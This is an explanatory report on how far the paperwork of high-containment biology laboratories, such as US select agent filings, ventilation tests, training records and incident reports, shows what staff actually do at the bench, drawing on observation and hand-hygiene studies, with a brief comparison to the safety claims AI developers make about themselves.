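# How Well Compliance Reporting Verifies Safety Practice in High-Containment Laboratories, and What This Means for AI Developers

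## What must a high-containment laboratory do, and what must it report?

Scientists in high-containment laboratories grow, alter and test pathogens that could kill the people who handle them or spread beyond the building. Some of these laboratories belong to public health agencies that identify dangerous infections, others to universities or to companies that test vaccines. Governments allow the work on conditions. Inspectors visit from time to time, but governments learn whether a laboratory meets the conditions largely from its own registration forms, written plans, test certificates, training records and incident reports. These compliance reports give a detailed picture of a laboratory's equipment, documents and courses. It is harder to establish how well they reflect what researchers do at the bench from day to day. Companies that develop advanced AI now raise a similar difficulty, since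 they publish accounts of their own safety measures that outsiders have little means of checking.

### The four biosafety levels

American laboratories sort their work into four biosafety levels (BSL), each a set of practices, equipment and building features matched to the risk. BSL-1 suits organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill, such as the harmless strains of *E. coli* used in teaching laboratories. Staff work at an open bench and wash their hands afterwards. BSL-2 covers agents of moderate hazard, such as *Salmonella*, which staff handle in rooms with restricted access. They do any work likely to splash or create a fine mist in a biological safety cabinet, an enclosed workspace whose airflow draws particles away from the worker and through a filter. Laboratories that keep infected animals follow a parallel scale, ABSL-1 to ABSL-4.

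High containment begins at BSL-3, the level for agents, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled. Staff must now do all open handling of infectious material in the cabinet. They enter the laboratory through two sets of self-closing doors, and the ventilation pulls air in from the corridor so that mist from a spill does not drift out. Sealed floors, walls and ceilings allow staff to decontaminate the room.

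The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) regulates US laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. According to its *Policy Statement* (2023), BSL-4 is for dangerous and exotic agents that spread easily through the air, cause severe or fatal disease and typically have no vaccine or treatment. Ebola and Marburg viruses belong at this level. Staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply, or work through gloves sealed into gas-tight cabinets. The laboratory filters its exhaust air and sterilizes its waste water. Much of the difference between the upper and lower levels is engineering, but a good part is staff conduct, such as opening centrifuges inside a cabinet.

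All of this is biosafety, which the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines as the practices, controls and infrastructure that reduce the risk of unintentional exposure or release. Biosecurity is the protection of dangerous agents and critical information about them against theft, misuse and deliberate release. A torn glove is a biosafety problem, whereas a missing vial is a biosecurity problem. The two can conflict over reporting, because the details that would let an outsider judge a laboratory's safety may also help a thief. For example, when a Federal Select Agent Program inspector fills in the checklist for a BSL-3 laboratory's yearly tests, the form becomes "Sensitive Select Agent Information", a label the program prints on the blank form.

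### The main American rules

In the United States, a high-containment laboratory's duties depend on which pathogens it holds, whether it alters their genes, and who funds the work. No single biosafety law governs every such laboratory.

The select agent regulations are legally binding on anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a select agent, meaning a pathogen or toxin on the federal list of those that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. The health department's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) jointly with the agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). In its annual report for 2024, FSAP counted 230 registered organizations, of which 36% were academic, 29% were run by non-federal governments and 17% were commercial. Just over half had registered for Tier 1 agents, the subset that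 officials consider most open to deliberate misuse that could cause mass casualties or severe economic damage.

The four levels come from a manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), which CDC publishes with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. The BMBL is advisory. Under the binding federal biosafety rule, published online in the eCFR as *§ 73.12 Biosafety*, a laboratory "should consider" the manual when it writes its plan. *Biosafety Guidance*, from the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP), allows comparable guidelines instead, but it also states that FSAP inspects against the current versions of the recognized standards. As early as 2012, the APHIS/CDC Select Agent Program's *BSL-3 Inspection Checklist* cited numbered BMBL paragraphs beside boxes for yes, no and not applicable, even for details such as whether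 the laboratory has a pest management program. A laboratory may therefore depart from the manual, but it should expect to defend the departure to an inspector who is using it.

The NIH Guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, which in practice means genetic engineering. Following them is a condition of funding, so an institution that breaks them could lose its grants. Each institution must have an Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) to review the work, with at least two members from outside the institution. Under the current rules, which NIH (2026) summarizes in a table of proposed changes, the institution must register this committee with NIH and update the registration every year. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* also requires the institution to post the minutes of all committee meetings since June 2025 on a public website.

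These rules overlap in places but also leave gaps. For example, a laboratory that grows ordinary tuberculosis bacteria at BSL-3 without altering their genes does not need select agent registration, and the NIH Guidelines do not cover that work, though general workplace safety law still does.

### One laboratory's year of paperwork

Suppose a university runs a BSL-3 laboratory that studies *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularemia. The bacterium is a Tier 1 select agent, the researchers modify its genes, and NIH pays for the project, so all the rules described so far apply to the laboratory.

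The year begins with registration because the laboratory's certificate is about to expire. Under the eCFR text of the select agent regulations, a certificate lasts three years at most. The university sends CDC an application package, Form 1, naming a Responsible Official to answer for compliance. The government must clear this person through a security risk assessment. The certificate will cover one physical location and specified agents and activities. To add a second pathogen later, the Responsible Official must apply for an amendment and wait for approval. CDC can require an inspection or a review of the laboratory's plans before it approves the registration or the amendment.

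The laboratory submits its biosafety plan with the renewal. The plan must describe the hazards of each agent and of the laboratory's procedures, the safeguards and work practices that protect staff and the public, and the validated methods for disinfecting or destroying anything the agent may have contaminated. It must also explain how staff keep select agents from contaminating other organisms in the same rooms. Because *Francisella tularensis* is a Tier 1 agent, the plan must include an occupational health program, and everyone with access must enroll. Each year the laboratory reviews the plan and holds at least one drill or exercise. It then records how the drill tested the plan, what problems came up, what it corrected, and who took part.

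The most demanding building test takes place before the laboratory opens. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2014) requires someone with experience of the ventilation system to show what happens when an exhaust fan fails, when the power goes out and when the power comes back. The laboratory passes if no air from inside gets past the containment boundary, and the anteroom counts as inside. A brief, weak rise in pressure is not an automatic failure. The tester can repeat the test with a smoke stick at the foot of the closed door to see which way the air moves.

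Once a laboratory has documented this test, it has to repeat the test only if it makes a major change, such as new fans or reprogrammed controls, or notices a major problem, such as alarms that do not work. A laboratory with a stable system can therefore still comply while relying on fifteen-year-old evidence of how its ventilation behaves in a power failure. Staff or contractors carry out eleven lighter checks at least once a year. They confirm by observation that air flows inward, test the alarms and the decontamination equipment, certify the filters and safety cabinets, look for cracks in the walls, replace worn seals and try the eyewash stations.

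The health and agriculture departments have parallel rules on training. CustomsMobile's *§ 121.15 Training*, a copy of the agricultural version, requires each person with approved access to receive training in biosafety, security and incident response that fits their work and the risks of the agents. New staff must complete this training before they enter an area where the laboratory handles or stores a select agent, with refresher training every year after that. For each person, the laboratory must record the date, a description of the training and how it verified that the person understood it, such as with a short written quiz.

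The Responsible Official must also have every registered space inspected once a year, with a written record of the findings and each correction. This is self-inspection, since the university chooses the inspector and keeps the record for FSAP to examine.

In October, a researcher lifts the lid of a centrifuge on the open bench and finds that a tube of culture has cracked. Because she may have inhaled the bacterium, the event counts as a release, the FSAP term for an occupational exposure or an escape past the primary containment barriers. The university must notify CDC immediately and send a more detailed report, Form 3, within seven days. Because the strain is genetically modified, NIH, the IBC and the university's biosafety officer must also be told immediately. If the tube had cracked inside a sealed rotor and she had opened the rotor inside a safety cabinet, the agent would have stayed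 behind its barriers and the laboratory would not have had to send CDC a Form 3.

### Results and inputs

Apart from the incident form, nearly everything in that file describes installations, procedures or training. The table compares what each group of records is supposed to ensure with what the laboratory writes down.

| Category | Result the regulator wants | What the laboratory records |
|---|---|---|
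| Installations | Air and agents stay inside the containment boundary, even when equipment fails | One test of failure conditions; yearly airflow observations, alarm checks, filter and cabinet certificates |
| Procedures | Staff work in ways that contain the agent | Biosafety plan, decontamination methods, yearly review, drill reports |
| Training | Each person can do their own work safely | Names, dates, course descriptions, the means of checking that people understood |

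The last two columns differ because regulators write standards in two ways. A prescriptive standard states the means, such as a drill every year or two self-closing doors. A performance-based standard states the result and leaves the means to the laboratory. The central sentence of the select agent biosafety rule is performance-based, requiring containment procedures to be "sufficient to contain the select agent or toxin". This approach makes sense because the precautions that suit a flask of bacteria do not suit an infected ferret, and a detailed list would soon be out of date. But someone then has to check whether the laboratory achieves the result.

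FSAP's checklist for the yearly BSL-3 tests illustrates how that happens. It has thirteen lines, each with boxes for yes, no and not applicable, and all cite the same sentence about sufficient containment. A few record a result, such as an observation that air moved inward. Others record upkeep, such as a contractor certifying the filters or maintenance staff servicing the fan motors. None concerns the way people handle a culture. FSAP covers conduct in other checklists, but some items there may also record only that an arrangement is in place. For example, one line in the 2012 list covers whether the supervisor ensures that staff receive appropriate training.

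So laboratories often report "performance" through inputs: equipment present, documents written, courses completed. The absence of infections and escapes is weak evidence of safe practice, because even a careless laboratory may go for years without one. Certificates and course lists exist in every laboratory, and an official can read them in an office. Drills come closer to testing practice, although staff generally know it is a drill and the laboratory writes the account.

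FSAP has tried to give the building tests a stronger legal basis. In January 2024, the government proposed adding verification of BSL-3 facilities, and its existing policy on annual internal inspections, to the regulations (Federal Register, 2024). The final rules of December 2024 changed the list of agents, but the biosafety and security changes were still under deliberation, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. As of August 2026, the biosafety rule showed no amendment since January 2017, so the yearly tests still rest on a policy statement that interprets one general sentence.

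### Canada and Britain

Canada regulates laboratories according to the pathogens they handle, regardless of who funds the research. Under the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, public and private laboratories need a license from the Public Health Agency of Canada to work with pathogens of moderate risk or higher, unless an exemption applies. License holders must meet a national biosafety standard and report exposures and accidental releases. The tuberculosis laboratory that falls into a gap between the American rules would need a license in Canada. In Britain, the main regulator is the Health and Safety Executive, which oversees workplace safety in general and treats pathogens as one more hazard that employers must control. Employers assess the risk and choose many of the precautions, although the law prescribes some containment measures for each level. Laboratories must notify the regulator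 before they first use hazardous agents, and they need its consent for the riskiest genetic modification work. Both systems have fewer gaps than the American one, but they still depend heavily on documents that laboratories write about themselves.

### Two American policies of 2026

In August 2026, NIH published a draft biosafety policy that would replace the NIH Guidelines. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new policy would cover laboratory research with nearly all agents that cause human disease, whether or not they are genetically modified. It would also cover research that NIH does not fund if the institution receives any NIH money. This would close the tuberculosis gap at most universities, but not at companies that take no NIH money.

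Under the draft, institutions would have to certify more than they do now. A senior official would sign a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for up to four years. Covered research could not proceed without this approval, according to a summary by CITI Program, which provides research compliance training. The assurance would identify lines of authority and biosafety staff and, as far as possible, link to public information on procedures, training, committee minutes and incidents. It would again describe arrangements, such as who is in charge of biosafety and where the institution keeps its procedures.

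The changes to incident reporting go further. Institutions can currently report in any format, and the public can obtain reports through freedom of information requests. Under the draft, an institution would have to notify NIH within 24 hours of certain serious incidents, including any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, and complete its report within 30 days. It would post every final report on its website, including reports on minor incidents that never go to NIH. NIH (2026) has drafted a mandatory form on which the institution would have to give the dates of the relevant training, name the root cause, explain what it has done about it, and state whether anyone departed from the written procedures.

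That last item is unusual in American biosafety paperwork because it is about practice. It is limited as evidence, though, because the institution would answer only after something had gone wrong and would be describing its own staff. The instructions also rule out attachments, so the account would come without logs or photographs unless NIH requested more information. For less serious events, NIH proposes a national data center to which institutions could send confidential, voluntary reports of near misses. NIH would not use these reports for enforcement as long as the event had caused no infection and no release into the environment.

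The draft is not in force, and the current NIH Guidelines continue to apply. Comments closed on October 19, 2026, and in November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still described the draft as under consideration.

The second policy, the Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, dates from July 20, 2026 and bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This is work that could have significant negative consequences for society and that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment. Federally funded research that might produce such an outcome can go ahead only after a new federal review body has examined the plans. The policy does not change the select agent regulations.

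The policy relies heavily on signatures. The lead scientist on each funding proposal must attest in writing whether the work meets the definition. The institution attests that the scientist has judged correctly, and a designated official certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate and truthful. Institutions must also submit a yearly report on relevant research that has no federal funding, run annual training, and keep a record of everyone who accepts and complies with the policy. If a reviewed project goes ahead, a committee at the institution checks at least annually that the scientist is following the agreed plan for limiting risk. An institution can lose its federal research funding for a false attestation and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years.

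As an outside check, each year the federal review body may randomly audit up to 25% of all negative attestations, in which scientists declare a project harmless. It is not required to do so, and the auditors would review whether the scientist classified the research correctly, so an attestation could pass even if people in the laboratory were opening their centrifuges on the bench.

Federal agencies had 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance on carrying out the policy. Harvard's list that month included no guidance from NIH, and the research that NIH had already identified as potentially dangerous remained on hold.

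## What can a report on installations, procedures and training prove?

The researcher who opened a centrifuge on the open bench and found a cracked tube may have worked in a laboratory with excellent compliance records. These could have included a current certificate for the safety cabinet, a written rule that staff open rotors inside it, and her passing result on a quiz about the rule. She could still have inhaled the bacterium even if every document was accurate.

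Seven conditions must hold for the installations, procedures and training described in a report to result in safe work. The laboratory must have installed the right equipment, and the equipment must work. It must have written a procedure, and the procedure must control the hazard when someone follows it. Staff must have taken the training, be able to perform the task, and follow the procedure every time. If any one of these conditions fails, the work can be unsafe even when the others hold. For example, a disinfection protocol that leaves the organism alive does not protect a careful, well-trained worker who follows it.

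| What has to be true | What the laboratory can submit | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The equipment is there | Drawings, inventories, photographs | Nearly everything, and one visit can confirm it |
| The equipment works | Test results, certificates | A good deal, if the test was recent and imitated the failure that matters |
| A procedure exists | The document | Everything |
| The procedure is effective | Validation data | A good deal with the data, nothing from the document alone |
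| Staff have taken the training | Names, dates, course outlines | Nearly everything |
| Staff are competent | Quiz scores, supervisors' signatures | Something about knowledge, less about skill |
| Staff follow the procedure every time | Usually a statement that they do | Very little |

### The yearly ventilation test at BSL-4

A report comes closest to proof when it covers ventilation at BSL-4. A BSL-4 laboratory must test its ventilation every year by simulating failures, whereas a BSL-3 laboratory with a stable system may rely on one such test for years. The Federal Select Agent Program gives its inspectors a checklist of the failures to simulate. Testers stop a supply or exhaust fan, and a redundant fan has to take over. They cut the normal power, and the backup power has to start automatically. Then they restore normal power, which could pressurize the rooms if the supply fans restart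 before the exhaust fans and push air in faster than it can leave. The laboratory passes if no air flows backward past the containment boundary and the return to normal power does not pressurize the rooms.

The test creates the emergency, so inspectors can see how the ventilation system responds instead of relying on design drawings. The system passes or fails on the direction of airflow, which instruments can record. An inspector's presence doesn't affect how well the fans run.

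The checklist also requires the laboratory, at least once a year, to recalibrate the gauges and sensors that monitor containment and confirm that the control system sends its alarms. Without this, a drifting gauge could show normal suction in a room that had lost it. As at BSL-3, major changes and faults also call for a new test, because earlier results are poor evidence about a system that has since been reprogrammed.

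Even so, the evidence usually reaches the regulator secondhand. The inspector ticks a box beside a statement that the laboratory performed and documented the test. The tick doesn't show whether the inspector studied the pressure recordings or only confirmed that a test report exists, although studying the recordings reveals much more.

The tests also take place in favorable conditions. The University of California's *High-Containment Facility Operations, Maintenance, & Validation Standard* (2025) requires yearly performance tests of the university's BSL-3 laboratories, including fan and power failures, which is more than federal policy requires. The laboratory generally closes for this work. Staff secure infectious materials, sterilize the waste and, where the risk calls for it, decontaminate the rooms. These precautions are sensible because cutting the power while someone is handling an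 open culture would be unsafe, but they mean that the tests measure how the equipment performs when nobody is working there. The standard also lets a campus delay the yearly validation after a local review, so a reader should check whether any tests were postponed.

When an exhaust fan fails in a laboratory, someone has to respond to the airflow alarm. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) drew on a risk assessment that their consulting firm had carried out for NIH. They put the median chance of the fan failing at roughly one-thirtieth of the chance that someone would respond wrongly to the alarm if it did. The human error figure is rough because they had to borrow error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. If it is even approximately right, the equipment is less likely to fail than the human response, although the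 equipment is the best-documented part of the system.

### Written procedures

A written procedure is a prediction that certain steps will control a certain hazard. The document proves only that someone made the prediction. To test a method for killing a pathogen, the laboratory has to apply it to the organism, or to a hardier substitute, and then try to grow any survivors. The test also has to match the laboratory's working conditions, since a treatment that sterilizes a thin suspension of bacteria may leave live cells in a thick one.

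The BSL-4 checklist requires laboratories to repeat the biological validation of their decontamination equipment at least once a year and to verify that its settings still match those at which the validation succeeded. A report that a laboratory has done both gives good grounds for believing that the equipment kills what it should, as long as staff load and run it as they did in the validation.

Many laboratories cannot supply such evidence for everything they do. *Assessment of biorisk management systems in high containment laboratories* (Appelt, Jacob and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 32 European laboratories and found that 25, including six working at BSL-4, did not meet the checklist item on validating their procedures for treating liquid waste. Such a laboratory could truthfully report that it had a procedure, and a regulator who checked only that the document existed would have no reason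 to worry. Having a procedure also doesn't ensure that cultures are dead before staff ship them. The US Army's Dugway Proving Ground, for example, shipped live anthrax spores that its procedure should have inactivated.

Performance-based rules make this problem harder to avoid, because the regulator often has no standard result to rely on, so it needs the laboratory's own validation data.

### Training and competence

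A training record shows that staff attended and perhaps that they passed a quiz. Regulators want to know more than that, but anything more is harder to measure. *Performance Metrics for Sustainable Biorisk Management* (Burnett and Kozlovac, 2012), a course from Sandia National Laboratories, uses training as a worked example. To measure whether a laboratory has trained its employees as planned, it suggests using the results of tests taken after the training. A manager could track the share of staff who took the test, the share who passed, or the change in the pass rate over time.

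These are reasonable measures of whether the course reached people, and a manager can calculate all of them without entering the laboratory. Burnett and Kozlovac gave a separate example of an indicator for how far employees apply the procedures, which a pass rate cannot measure. One of their slides quotes the safety specialist John DeLaHunt: "Records merely take time and paper to create; results take time and attention." They also warned against choosing an indicator because it is easy to measure.

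A quiz is especially weak evidence of competence when the task is manual. A person may know how to transfer a culture and still spill it. Kim, Wyneken and colleagues (2024), in *Rate of Errors During Routine Biological Manipulations*, measured how often people make such errors. At two American universities, volunteers in training laboratories repeatedly pipetted a harmless tracer into plastic plates with 96 small wells. After each plate, the researchers checked the work area for spilled tracer. They estimated a median of about 4 errors per 1,000 manipulations for volunteers with significant laboratory experience, and about 8 for those with little.

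Experience halved the error rate, but if filling each well counts as one manipulation, even the experienced volunteer would make an error on about one plate in three. The volunteers also had to say when they thought they had made a mistake, and they caught at most 52% of their errors. A worker who reported every spill she noticed would therefore leave about half of her spills unreported.

Kim and colleagues also ran blinded trials in clinical laboratories in Brazil, Jordan and Tunisia. They put dummy samples into the normal workflow and examined the surfaces at the end of the shift. The error rates were comparable to those of the American volunteers, so the volunteers' errors probably did not come from carelessness with a liquid they knew to be harmless.

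Few such errors would infect anyone, and at BSL-3 the safety cabinet should contain the spills. But the cabinet protects only the people who use it, so the rate of ordinary errors makes it more important to know whether they use it.

### How 32 European laboratories assessed themselves

The survey by Appelt and colleagues gives an unusually detailed picture of what high-containment laboratories report about themselves. In 2016 and 2017, biosafety officers at 32 laboratories in 18 countries completed and signed the survey, which covered 14 elements of safety and security, from door locks to staff recruitment. Twenty-five laboratories worked with bacteria at BSL-3. The other seven worked with viruses at BSL-4, five using pressurized suits and two using sealed cabinets. The survey used a checklist that Lloyd, Ippolito and colleagues had developed with a network of 29 BSL-3 and six BSL-4 laboratories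 (*Integrated European Checklist for Laboratory Biorisk Management*, 2015).

The researchers counted a laboratory as fully compliant with an element only if it met every applicable item. The table gives the results for ten areas of the checklist.

| Area of the checklist | BSL-3 laboratories in full compliance (of 25) | BSL-4 laboratories in full compliance (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Containment perimeter | 22 (88%) | 7 (100%) |
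| Handling infectious material | 22 (88%) | 7 (100%) |
| Standard microbiological practices | 18 (72%) | 7 (100%) |
| Required documents | 14 (56%) | 5 (71%) |
| Recruitment, competence and training | 13 (52%) | 7 (100%) |
| Design and infrastructure | 12 (48%) | 4 (57%) |
| Personal protective equipment | 12 (48%) | 1 (14%) |
| Ventilation | 9 (36%) | 4 (57%) |
| Maintenance and calibration records | 8 (32%) | 4 (57%) |
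| Emergency plans and responses | 7 (28%) | 4 (57%) |

The low figures make compliance look worse than it was, because a laboratory could meet 24 of the 25 items in the BSL-3 emergency chapter and still miss full compliance. Taken together, the laboratories met at least 83% of the items in every element. Some gaps were minor, such as drawers without catches to stop them falling out, but others could matter a great deal in an accident. Eight of the BSL-3 laboratories held no yearly emergency exercise, four did not test their backup power, and 20 did not involve outside emergency responders in their training. BSL-3 laboratories in the same country also differed considerably, so national approval alone is weak evidence of how a particular laboratory operates.

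The biosafety officers disclosed all of these gaps themselves, which supports self-assessment, at least for things an officer can count or look up. But the researchers had made the laboratories anonymous, and no license depended on the checklist. An officer with a license at stake might disclose less.

The high scores are harder to interpret. Laboratories did best on handling infectious material and on the containment perimeter, and fairly well on standard working practices. Bench work may really be a strength of these laboratories. But the items under standard practices include lockers for street clothes, drinking water outside the laboratory and correct labels on chemicals, which are arrangements an officer can confirm on a short walk through the building. One item under infectious material does concern conduct, requiring staff to do all open work with infectious materials in a safety cabinet.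 An officer might tick it after watching people work for a month, or because the laboratory's manual forbids anything else, and the completed form doesn't show which.

Appelt and colleagues acknowledged that they relied on the laboratories for accurate answers and did not confirm them directly, and they recommended visits by outside experts in the future. The checklist has spaces for the signatures of biosafety and biosecurity staff, the laboratory manager and the director of the institute, all of whom work for the organization under assessment. Lloyd and colleagues themselves recommended independent reviews about every three to five years. The sample was also not random, because national authorities had nominated the laboratories for a European network on dangerous pathogens.

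### Watching people at work

Checking how closely such answers match conduct requires observing people at work. In *Factors associated with biosafety level-2 research workers' laboratory exit handwashing behaviors*, Johnston, Merrill and colleagues (2016) examined whether workers followed two BSL-2 rules. Staff should take off their gloves and wash their hands before leaving the laboratory, because droplets too small to see contaminate gloves, hands and equipment. The researchers observed 93 workers in 21 university laboratories and surveyed them about their own habits.

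Workers said they took off their gloves on 73.7% of exits, but the observers recorded 43.0%. For handwashing, workers reported 35.5% and the observers recorded 8.2%. Although many workers admitted to breaking the rule, they still overstated their handwashing more than fourfold. A biosafety officer who relied on what staff told her would report a figure far above the truth, even if nobody meant to deceive her.

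In the same study, average compliance was 14.1% in laboratories with a written handwashing policy and 1.1% in laboratories without one. This suggests that a written policy has some value, although the difference only just reached statistical significance and the laboratories with a policy may have differed in other ways. But a regulator who verified that the policy existed would not have learned that workers broke it on about six exits out of seven. Among the attitudes and social influences that the survey measured, the example of supervisors and coworkers had the strongest association with compliance, and a file of procedures and certificates contains almost nothing about that.

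Some risky habits do not appear in most reports. In another set of observations at 21 BSL-2 laboratories, 67 of 93 workers touched their faces at least once during tasks such as growing cells and harvesting viruses. The average was 2.6 touches an hour, most often to the nose or forehead. Touching the face can carry a pathogen from a contaminated glove to the nose or eyes, and a worker can do it while following every item on a typical checklist.

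### When staff know that someone is watching

Observation also has a weakness, because people often behave better when they know someone is watching. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect. The best measurements of it come from hospitals, where infection control teams have spent years counting how often staff clean their hands at the moments they should, such as before touching a patient.

*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared open and secret observation at a large teaching hospital in Taiwan. The open observers, mostly nurses, were a familiar part of the hospital's routine. The secret observers were mainly medical students on rotation, who memorized a short code for each event and wrote it down later. Both groups had nearly identical training. The researchers matched 3,047 pairs of observations by occupation,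 department, location and time of day. Staff cleaned their hands on 78% of occasions when open observers were watching and on 55% when secret observers were.

Open observation raised nurses' compliance more than physicians', enough to reverse their ranking. Nurses complied 84% of the time and physicians 68% under open observation, compared with 54% and 57% under secret observation. In the outpatient clinics, compliance was 65% when observation was open and 24% when it was secret. A manager who saw only the open observations would have concluded that the physicians needed attention. A regulator who ranked laboratories by what staff did during announced visits could make a similar mistake, rewarding those whose staff change their behavior most when watched.

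In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) used dispensers that logged every dose of hand sanitizer in a German intensive care unit. A trained student also openly observed ten morning sessions and recorded 70% compliance. From the dispenser data, the researchers estimated that compliance without an observer was about 53%. Dispenser use rose when observation began and returned to its earlier level as soon as it ended. In previous years, a hygiene specialist whom the staff knew well had recorded compliance between 80% and 85%.

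These staff evidently knew what the rules required. The hospital had promoted hand hygiene for years, the unit had received extra training immediately before the study, and staff cleaned their hands more often when someone was watching. A training record or certificate of competence for this unit would have been accurate, but it would have been a poor guide to how often staff cleaned their hands when unobserved.

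Staff used sanitizer more often when they were watched, but they used about the same amount each time, 2.9 milliliters under observation and 2.8 without it. This fits the results of Kim and colleagues, whose volunteers knew they were in an experiment and made errors at about the same rate as clinical staff who did not know which samples were dummies. Being watched may make people much more willing to take a precaution while doing little to improve their technique. If so, an announced inspection can fairly test how skilled staff are, but it is a poor way to find out whether they skip steps when they are busy.

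Not every hospital shows the effect. *Comparison of overtly and covertly observed hand antisepsis adherence*, a study of intensive care units in Iran, found 58.4% compliance under open observation and 60.3% under secret observation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Burdens of infection control on healthcare workers*, a review, cites an analysis of earlier studies in which the effect ranged from −6.9% to 65.3%. Regulators therefore have no standard correction to subtract from an observed score.

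Secret observation also has problems, because staff sometimes notice the observer and observers may see too much of one shift or one group of workers. The American guidance *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene* nonetheless advises hospitals not to use open observation to measure how often staff clean their hands in routine care. It recommends open observation for other purposes, such as checking technique and correcting lapses on the spot.

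### From BSL-2 and hospitals to high containment

There are good reasons to expect better conduct at BSL-3 and BSL-4. Engineering removes some choices, since a person who works in a pressurized suit at BSL-4 is unlikely to forget to wear it. Entering and leaving takes longer, so people do it less often. This may help, because Johnston and colleagues found that workers who never washed their hands left the laboratory an average of 5.4 times an hour, compared with 2.8 for those who sometimes did. Fear may also help. In the observations of face touching, workers who considered a possible infection more severe touched their faces less, although the relationship was modest. Researchers at BSL-3 can also usually plan the day's work in advance, whereas hospital nurses have to clean their hands many times a shift while patients wait.

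The spill rates probably carry over best to BSL-3. Staff there also work by hand, often with the same kinds of pipettes, and extra gloves are unlikely to make them more precise. The tendency to overstate one's own compliance should carry over too, since working at a higher containment level doesn't improve people's memory of what they did. But the gap between reported and actual compliance may not be the same size, so it would be a mistake to assume that only 8% of BSL-3 staff wash their hands on the way out.

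Accident records show that laboratory staff depart from procedures, with serious results. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a review of certification systems, cites a study of 309 infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, of which 69.3% involved procedural errors by staff. That figure covers several containment levels. It also doesn't show how often staff make errors at the bench, because nobody counted the times they followed the procedure or broke it without consequences.

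The levels are also less separate in practice than on paper. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* reports that exposures linked to procedures often occurred when staff opened or examined cultures on an open bench without knowing that the cultures contained a higher-risk pathogen. In such cases staff depend on their BSL-2 habits for protection, even if the pathogen would have required stricter precautions had someone identified it sooner.

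Knowing the organism does not guarantee caution either. *Fatal Meningococcal Disease in a Laboratory Worker* describes an inspection after a worker in California died in 2012. The inspection team observed that staff spread and scraped plates of *Neisseria meningitidis*, which causes meningitis and blood infections, on the open bench. Recommended practice was to avoid scraping the plates or to do it in a safety cabinet.

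Direct measurements from high-containment laboratories are still scarce. When Ritterson and Casagrande looked for data on human error in biological laboratories, they found only one source, a study of animal bites suffered by veterinary technicians. Experiments by Kim and colleagues, including Casagrande, have since provided some of the missing data, but they took place in training and clinical laboratories. The hospital and BSL-2 studies therefore give good reason to distrust a laboratory's own account of daily practice, but they are a poor basis for estimating how inaccurate that account is.

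### How much should a clean report change a reader's mind?

A calculation with invented figures shows why accurate reports can still be weak evidence. Suppose a country has 1,000 high-containment laboratories, and 800 of them follow good practice from day to day. Of those 800 laboratories, 98% file a clean compliance report. The other 200 do not follow good practice, but 85% of them also file a clean report, because they too have certified cabinets, written procedures and trained staff.

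The regulator then receives 954 clean reports, 784 from laboratories with good practice and 170 from laboratories without it. A laboratory with a clean report therefore has about an 82% chance (784 in 954) of following good practice. The regulator's estimate before reading the report was 80%, so a year of reporting has raised it by about two percentage points.

Now suppose the regulator has a check that examines laboratory work more directly, and that 95% of the good laboratories and 40% of the others would pass it. Then 760 good laboratories and 80 poor ones pass, so a pass raises the regulator's confidence that a laboratory is good to about 90%. The check fails 40 good laboratories, whereas the report flagged only 16, but it is still far more informative because poor laboratories are much less likely to pass it.

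The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of good laboratories' pass rate to poor laboratories' pass rate. That ratio is 98 to 85, or about 1.15, for the report and 95 to 40, or about 2.4, for the check. The odds that a laboratory follows good practice start at 4 to 1, and a pass multiplies them by the ratio, giving about 4.6 to 1 after a clean report and 9.5 to 1 after the check. If poor laboratories filed clean reports as often as good ones, the ratio would be 1 and the report would provide no evidence of good practice, even if every line in it were true. A longer report would help only if poor laboratories found the new items harder to satisfy than good ones did.

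The same report can be strong evidence for a narrower claim, that the ventilation copes with a fan failure. A BSL-4 laboratory whose backup fan does not start is very unlikely to pass an honest ventilation test, so the likelihood ratio for this claim is high. It would be a mistake to conclude from working fans that the staff also work safely.

In this example, reports that admit problems carry more information than clean ones. Only 46 laboratories file them, and 16 of those follow good practice, so an admission lowers confidence in a laboratory's practice from 80% to about 35%. If a regulator punished these admissions and poor laboratories responded by filing clean reports too, the ratio would fall toward 1 and the regulator would lose its most useful signal.

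The results also depend on the assumed share of laboratories that follow good practice. If only half did, a clean report would raise confidence from 50% to about 54%, and the closer check would raise it to about 70%. To replace these invented percentages with real ones, researchers would have to compare reports with observed practice in the same high-containment laboratories, as Johnston and colleagues did for gloves and handwashing in BSL-2 laboratories.

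## What do incident reports show, and what do they miss?

Incident reports are the nearest thing regulators have to data on outcomes, because they describe what went wrong in a laboratory. Certificates, procedures and training records describe the precautions it has put in place. But the number of incident reports is hard to interpret, since it depends on how much work the laboratory does, how often things go wrong, and how often staff notice and report it.

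### What US laboratories must report

Laboratories must notify FSAP and complete Form 3 for any theft, loss, or release of a select agent. A theft occurs when someone takes material without authorization, and a loss occurs when the laboratory cannot account for material. The laboratory must report a loss even if the missing vial later turns up.

The duty also applies to laboratories that have never registered with the program. For example, a hospital laboratory that cultures a patient's blood and identifies *Brucella melitensis*, a select agent, must report the finding to FSAP and then destroy the sample, transfer it to a registered organization or register itself. If staff worked with the culture on an open bench before identifying it, the hospital must also report a release.

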